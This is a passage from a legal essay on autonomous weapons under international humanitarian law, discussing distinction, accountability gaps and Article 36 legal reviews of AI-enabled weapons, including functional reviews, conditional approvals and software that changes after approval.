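That reply would also excuse an officer who sent soldiers into the same building with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, knowing that some of those people would be cleaners. It would be hard to call those deaths incidental, because Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Wood's example shows that refusing to use an autonomous weapon can lead to civilian deaths, but it is much less convincing as proof that the drone complies with distinction. It also assumes that the attacker knows the drone's error rate inside a real office.

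### Which soldiers to compare them with

Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, divide scholars into "techno-pessimists", who believe that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL, and those who are more optimistic. Heller's 2023 article argues that the pessimists compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers are often exhausted and frightened, and decades of psychological research show that people make bad decisions under such conditions. Heller accepts that compassion sometimes leads a soldier to hold fire, but thinks that stress and anger do far more damage. He considers it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than people do.

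Comparing autonomous weapons with real soldiers is right, because IHL has never demanded perfect soldiers and it would be odd to demand perfect machines. The forecast is less certain, although progress in AI since 2023 has made it more plausible. A machine without fear still has to work out whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a shopkeeper, and the people who choose its training images and set its thresholds have their own biases. Its mistakes may also spread more widely than a tired soldier's, since a fault in shared software could make a thousand munitions misjudge the same kind of object on the same day.

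Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", a check on the weapon before anyone uses it. The objection he finds most persuasive comes from outside IHL and is that democracies may find it easier to go to war if machines reduce casualties. But he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose A's munition destroys the civilian weather radar and kills two technicians. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned the United Nations that autonomous weapons may be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". Human Rights Watch feared that this lack of accountability would also weaken the law's power to deter.

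The munition itself cannot be guilty. *Warfare* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a machine has no mens rea, the guilty mind that criminal law generally requires. It suggests that the person who chose to use the machine may be a better candidate for blame. The UN guiding principles of 2019 also leave responsibility with people, but several people and institutions contributed to the strike, and each is subject to different legal requirements.

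| Who | What responsibility requires | Where a gap may open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | For a war crime, usually intent and knowledge, such as aiming at people known to be civilians | The operator expected the munition to hit a military radar |
| Commander | Personal fault in ordering the attack, or failure to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about | A machine cannot commit a crime, so there may be no subordinate's crime to prevent |
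| Programmer | Intent, or knowing assistance with someone else's crime | The programmer wrote the code years earlier and knew nothing of the attack |
| Manufacturer | In product liability, usually a defect that caused the harm | The weapon met its specification, or no court will hear foreign victims |
| State | Conduct attributable to the state that breaches IHL, generally without proof of a guilty mind | A reasonable mistake may breach no rule, and often no court has jurisdiction |

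*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, on failures to act and the duties of commanders. These articles concern commanders who fail to control other people, so they fit a munition poorly. But a commander who launches one over the village, knowing that it will probably strike the weather radar and kill the technicians, is directly answerable for that decision, even if no subordinate has committed a crime.

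A more troubling gap arises when different people know different things. The programmer may know that the munition mistakes one weather radar in twenty for a military one, but has never heard of the village. The commander knows about the village and the weather radar, but has not been told the error rate. Together they know enough to foresee the deaths, but neither has the state of mind that a war crime requires.

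Heller considers such accountability gaps "significantly overstated" and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. This argument has considerable merit. International criminal law does not hold someone responsible for every unlawful death. A human pilot who honestly mistakes a wedding convoy for a military one does not commit a war crime, and the bereaved families may never see anyone on trial.

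But after the wedding strike, investigators can question the pilot and may find that it was an honest error, or that the pilot saw the children and fired anyway. Pilots who know they may have to explain what they saw have a reason to look carefully. With the autonomous munition, nobody was making a choice at the moment of the strike, so investigators can question only people who decided earlier and knew less.

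How much this matters depends on how predictable the weapon is. The attacker in Wood's example knows that the drone will probably shoot three to five civilians, and could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. Launching a weapon over a town without knowing how it will behave may be reckless. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

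If a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and it fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the lack of a culprit is no great injustice. The split between the programmer and the commander is worse, because the deaths were avoidable. It is also easier to fix, since a state can require developers to tell commanders a weapon's error rates and the conditions under which those rates were measured.

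State responsibility does not require proof of a guilty mind. Some lawyers want to build on it with "war torts", which would make states liable for serious violations of IHL caused by their autonomous weapons. Modern tort law developed in a similar way, in response to the accidents of the Industrial Revolution. The technicians' families would not have to wait for a criminal conviction, but they would have to show a serious violation. They might receive nothing if A's commander made a reasonable mistake.

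## How states can legally review an autonomous weapon before using it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to check in advance whether new weapons are legal. If testing shows that a munition mistakes one weather radar in twenty for a military one, the state can act on this before any commander launches it. *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, examines what such checks can achieve. JCSL published it online in 2022 and in its Summer 2023 issue. The full text, including its three fictional test cases, was not available, but the authors' other publications and later work that cites the article show their method and several of their conclusions.

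Copeland, who is responsible for the Australian Defence Force's Article 36 reviews, has since developed the approach into a book (Copeland 2024). Liivoja leads a research group on law and the future of war at the University of Queensland. The group's publication list, *Research Papers*, includes another JCSL article, Tim McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022).

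### The duty in Article 36

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore reject a weapon, approve it, or approve it only for certain uses.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the Protocol. It is doubtful that customary law extends the duty to other states. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, names Israel and the United States as the only non-parties known to carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The ICRC derives a duty to review from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect IHL and ensure that others respect it. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty is narrower than the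 one in Article 36, because it concerns only IHL and applies only before a weapon enters service.

A "weapon" includes the parts that are integral to an attack, such as the sensor that guides a missile. "Means" of warfare include other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan, citing the JCSL article, puts the Israeli decision-support systems Lavender and Gospel in this group because they help people find targets. Software that only helps an aircraft navigate does not need a review. "Methods" are the general ways a force uses its weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones.

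A state's duty to review a weapon begins at the research stage. If it pays a university to research a new munition, it must consider the law, although the first review can be brief. If it buys the finished munition abroad, it must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's approval.

The reviewer must apply all international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. Two states could therefore reach different answers about the same weapon if only one has joined a particular treaty.

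### A step for the software

International law does not prescribe a procedure. In Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, Copeland describes four steps that states usually follow. For A's radar-hunting munition, they would go roughly as follows:

1. A decides whether the item needs a review under its own definition of a weapon, means or method of warfare. The munition clearly does.
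2. The reviewer looks for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts it. No treaty specifically bans munitions that hunt radars.
3. The reviewer asks whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. An ordinary explosive warhead that A can direct at military radars should pass.
4. A may add restrictions of its own, such as a policy against using the munition near towns.

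These steps leave out most of the law on targeting because the soldier using a weapon must normally apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A reviewer can therefore approve a rifle without predicting whom each soldier will shoot. But A's munition selects which radar to attack, and under these steps alone A could approve the warhead and the airframe without checking whether the software can tell a military radar from a civilian one. In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland concluded that the traditional process was insufficient for this reason.

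Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" of any software that performs a task the targeting rules govern. For the munition, that task is matching radar signals. The reviewer identifies the relevant legal rule, decides what standard the software must meet, and obtains data on its performance. Testers then run the software through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, since it may work lawfully in one setting but not in another. The reviewer also determines how much human control the weapon needs and who is responsible for each decision.

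The hardest part of a review is choosing the standard the weapon must meet. International law doesn't specify what percentage of targets a weapon must identify correctly, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine must match a trained soldier or do better. Proportionality is even harder to test in advance, because reviewers in a laboratory cannot weigh the military advantage of a future strike against its harm to civilians. At most, they can check that the weapon's settings allow the commander to make that judgement before launch, and require the commander to make it.

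Copeland would also spread the review over the weapon's whole life. In an "informative" stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. They could ask for a radio link to recall the munition, since adding one is still cheap at this point. In the "determinative" stage, before the weapon is used in war, the state decides whether it is lawful. The state then monitors the weapon in a "governance" stage.

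### What a conditional approval might contain

In reviews of autonomous weapons, conditions on use matter more than outright rejection, because most of the legal risk comes from where and how a force uses the weapons. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders give an example involving a conventional weapon, in which a review of a mortar may recommend against firing it at targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk to them.

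Buchan applies the same idea to a driverless vehicle with a machine gun, again citing the JCSL article. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes well between soldiers and civilians when it moves slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less well at speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it distinguishes well.

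Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, gives a similar example in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025). His hypothetical drone recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles in tests but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them.

Suppose a group of these drones comes across five armoured vehicles and twenty school buses in a day. On average they would attack about five armoured vehicles and two buses, so more than a quarter of their strikes would hit buses. If drones with the same software came across five armoured vehicles and only one bus at night, about 2% of their strikes would hit buses. A reviewer therefore needs to know what else will be on the road, as well as the error rates, to judge whether the drone is safe to use.

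Trumbull suggests flying at night, keeping the drone at least 500 feet from schools and using a smaller warhead in towns. These limits are sensible, but they depend on civilians keeping to their peacetime routines. In a war, families may flee a town by bus after dark. A reviewer who approves the drone for night use should tell commanders this, so that they notice when those routines change. The approval should also give commanders the drone's error rates, which the programmers know.

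But good test results may not mean much if nobody can explain them. Buchan points out that developers often do not know why a neural network, the type of software behind most modern AI, behaves as it does, so its success in telling soldiers from civilians could be partly luck. The training data may be incomplete, and an enemy may alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan would require the technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer should restrict it to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and if none of those restrictions is enough, the state can't use it.

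### Few known reviews, and no outside judge

This all depends on states doing the reviews. Fewer than 20 countries are known to do so, according to a 2019 figure that Buchan quotes. Even if all of them were parties to the Protocol, they would make up less than an eighth of its members. The true number could be higher, because states often classify their reviews. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) compiled the review procedures of the United States and eight European or Pacific countries.

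*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), which Sanders and Copeland wrote before co-authoring the JCSL article, says that limited practice and the lack of standard methods made legal reviews less useful. It still describes them as critical for keeping unlawful systems out of use.

Boulanin notes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that assessing autonomy takes significant technical and financial resources, which gives states a reason to share information. A small country that buys a few dozen munitions can hardly repeat the manufacturer's tests. But the test results that would help it most are the ones the seller has most reason to keep secret, because an enemy could use them to fool the weapon.

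The campaign group Article 36 (2016) objects that even when states conduct reviews, they judge their own weapons, with no international oversight, agreed standards or duty to publish. A defence ministry that has spent years and a great deal of money on a weapon may not welcome a lawyer's finding that it is unlawful. Article 36 and Harvard's human rights clinic looked for remedies in other fields of regulation. These included publishing some results, involving independent bodies in enforcement and reopening a review when new evidence of harm appears.

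States have so far preferred to share their review practices voluntarily. The UK government (2016) reported that fourteen states had discussed their procedures at a forum in 2015. Australia then organised meetings specifically on autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Experts from eight states attended the 2024 meeting, according to *Weapons* (2024), a blog post that quotes the meeting's report. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national practices that government experts presented in Geneva.

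Australia has gone further than most states by publishing its guide to legal reviews, dated April 2024. The guide includes Copeland's functional step. In March 2024, Copeland wrote that the Australian forces would try it out over the next 12 to 24 months. The introduction to the same series in Articles of War also mentions the Netherlands' experience in making its reviews more transparent.

States that have no review procedure can use these exchanges as a source to copy from. The exchanges do much less to address the complaint that states judge their own weapons, because a published method does not show whether a state applied it honestly to a particular weapon. Governments could publish more without exposing a weapon's weaknesses, for example by confirming that a review took place and releasing the weapon's main conditions of use.

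### When the software changes after approval

A weapon that learns only during development has fixed software by the time of its final review. But one that keeps learning in the field may behave differently when a commander launches it than it did when lawyers approved it.

Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders favour reviewing a weapon throughout its life, as does the Australian guide. Buchan disagrees because Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and he thinks an existing weapon becomes new only when it undergoes a material change. Modifying software that defends a state's own network so that it pursues attackers into the attackers' networks would count as a material change, but making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not.

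Buchan's reading fits the treaty's wording better, but it is easiest to apply when a person makes the change and so knows about it. If a munition gradually adjusts its own behaviour, someone has to keep checking it to find out whether a material change has occurred. In practice, that comes close to the monitoring Copeland proposes, even if the law requires a full new review only occasionally.

Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, but periodic reviews after deployment may come too late to do that. A munition could learn something in April that causes it to kill people in May, before its next review in June. One answer is for each review to cover everything the weapon could plausibly learn before the next one, which is realistic only if engineers restrict what it can learn. They might let the munition find a better angle of approach to a radar, but prevent it from accepting a weaker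 match with its signal library, since that would put the weather radar at greater risk. Five hundred munitions that learn separately could also become five hundred slightly different weapons, and nobody is going to review each of them at the front.

Software can also change faster than lawyers can review it. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a November 2025 Articles of War post by the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes an exercise in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise them, and soldiers need an update within hours. Under Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates its legal approval, and a single office in the Army's legal service must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep up with a war like the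 one in Ukraine. They suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, delegating some approvals to regional commands, and having a central board fast-track urgent cases, possibly using AI to sort them. They also want the Army to define more strictly when retraining a system counts as a substantial change.

That definition will be difficult to write. Software that has learned to recognise tanks covered in tyres might also start attacking lorries that carry tyres, yet the update may look minor because its purpose is still to find tanks. A lawyer in the field could reasonably insist that engineers first rerun the original tests for civilian vehicles, which might take minutes on a computer. But those tests could miss the mistake unless engineers add new images of lorries loaded with tyres.

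### Lawful weapons that states might still ban

Buchan stresses that Article 36 does not require an ethical assessment, so a reviewer who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose which person to kill cannot reject a weapon on that ground alone. Some lawyers would bring such objections into the review through the Martens Clause, a provision that protects people in cases that treaties do not cover through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If those phrases set a legal standard of their own, reviewers might have to reject many weapons that target people. Buchan thinks state practice does not support that reading and regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States has likewise denied that the clause prohibits any particular weapon.

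Anti-personnel mines show how much legal review leaves to politics. In 1990 a reviewer could have approved many types of mine for use under certain restrictions. The states that joined the 1997 treaty banned them anyway because of the harm mines had done to civilians over decades in many countries, which a review of a single model would not have measured.

*Autonomous weapon systems*, by the campaign group Article 36, argues that reviews will not work properly for autonomous weapons until states accept a specific legal duty of human control. Copeland's functional review already asks how much control a weapon needs, but only to make sure that it can comply with existing rules. If a state believes that its software complies without a person's involvement, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not oblige it to add one. A new treaty could impose that duty. Buchan argues that a state must carry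 out a new review when its legal obligations change, so states that accepted the duty would also have to review weapons they had already approved.
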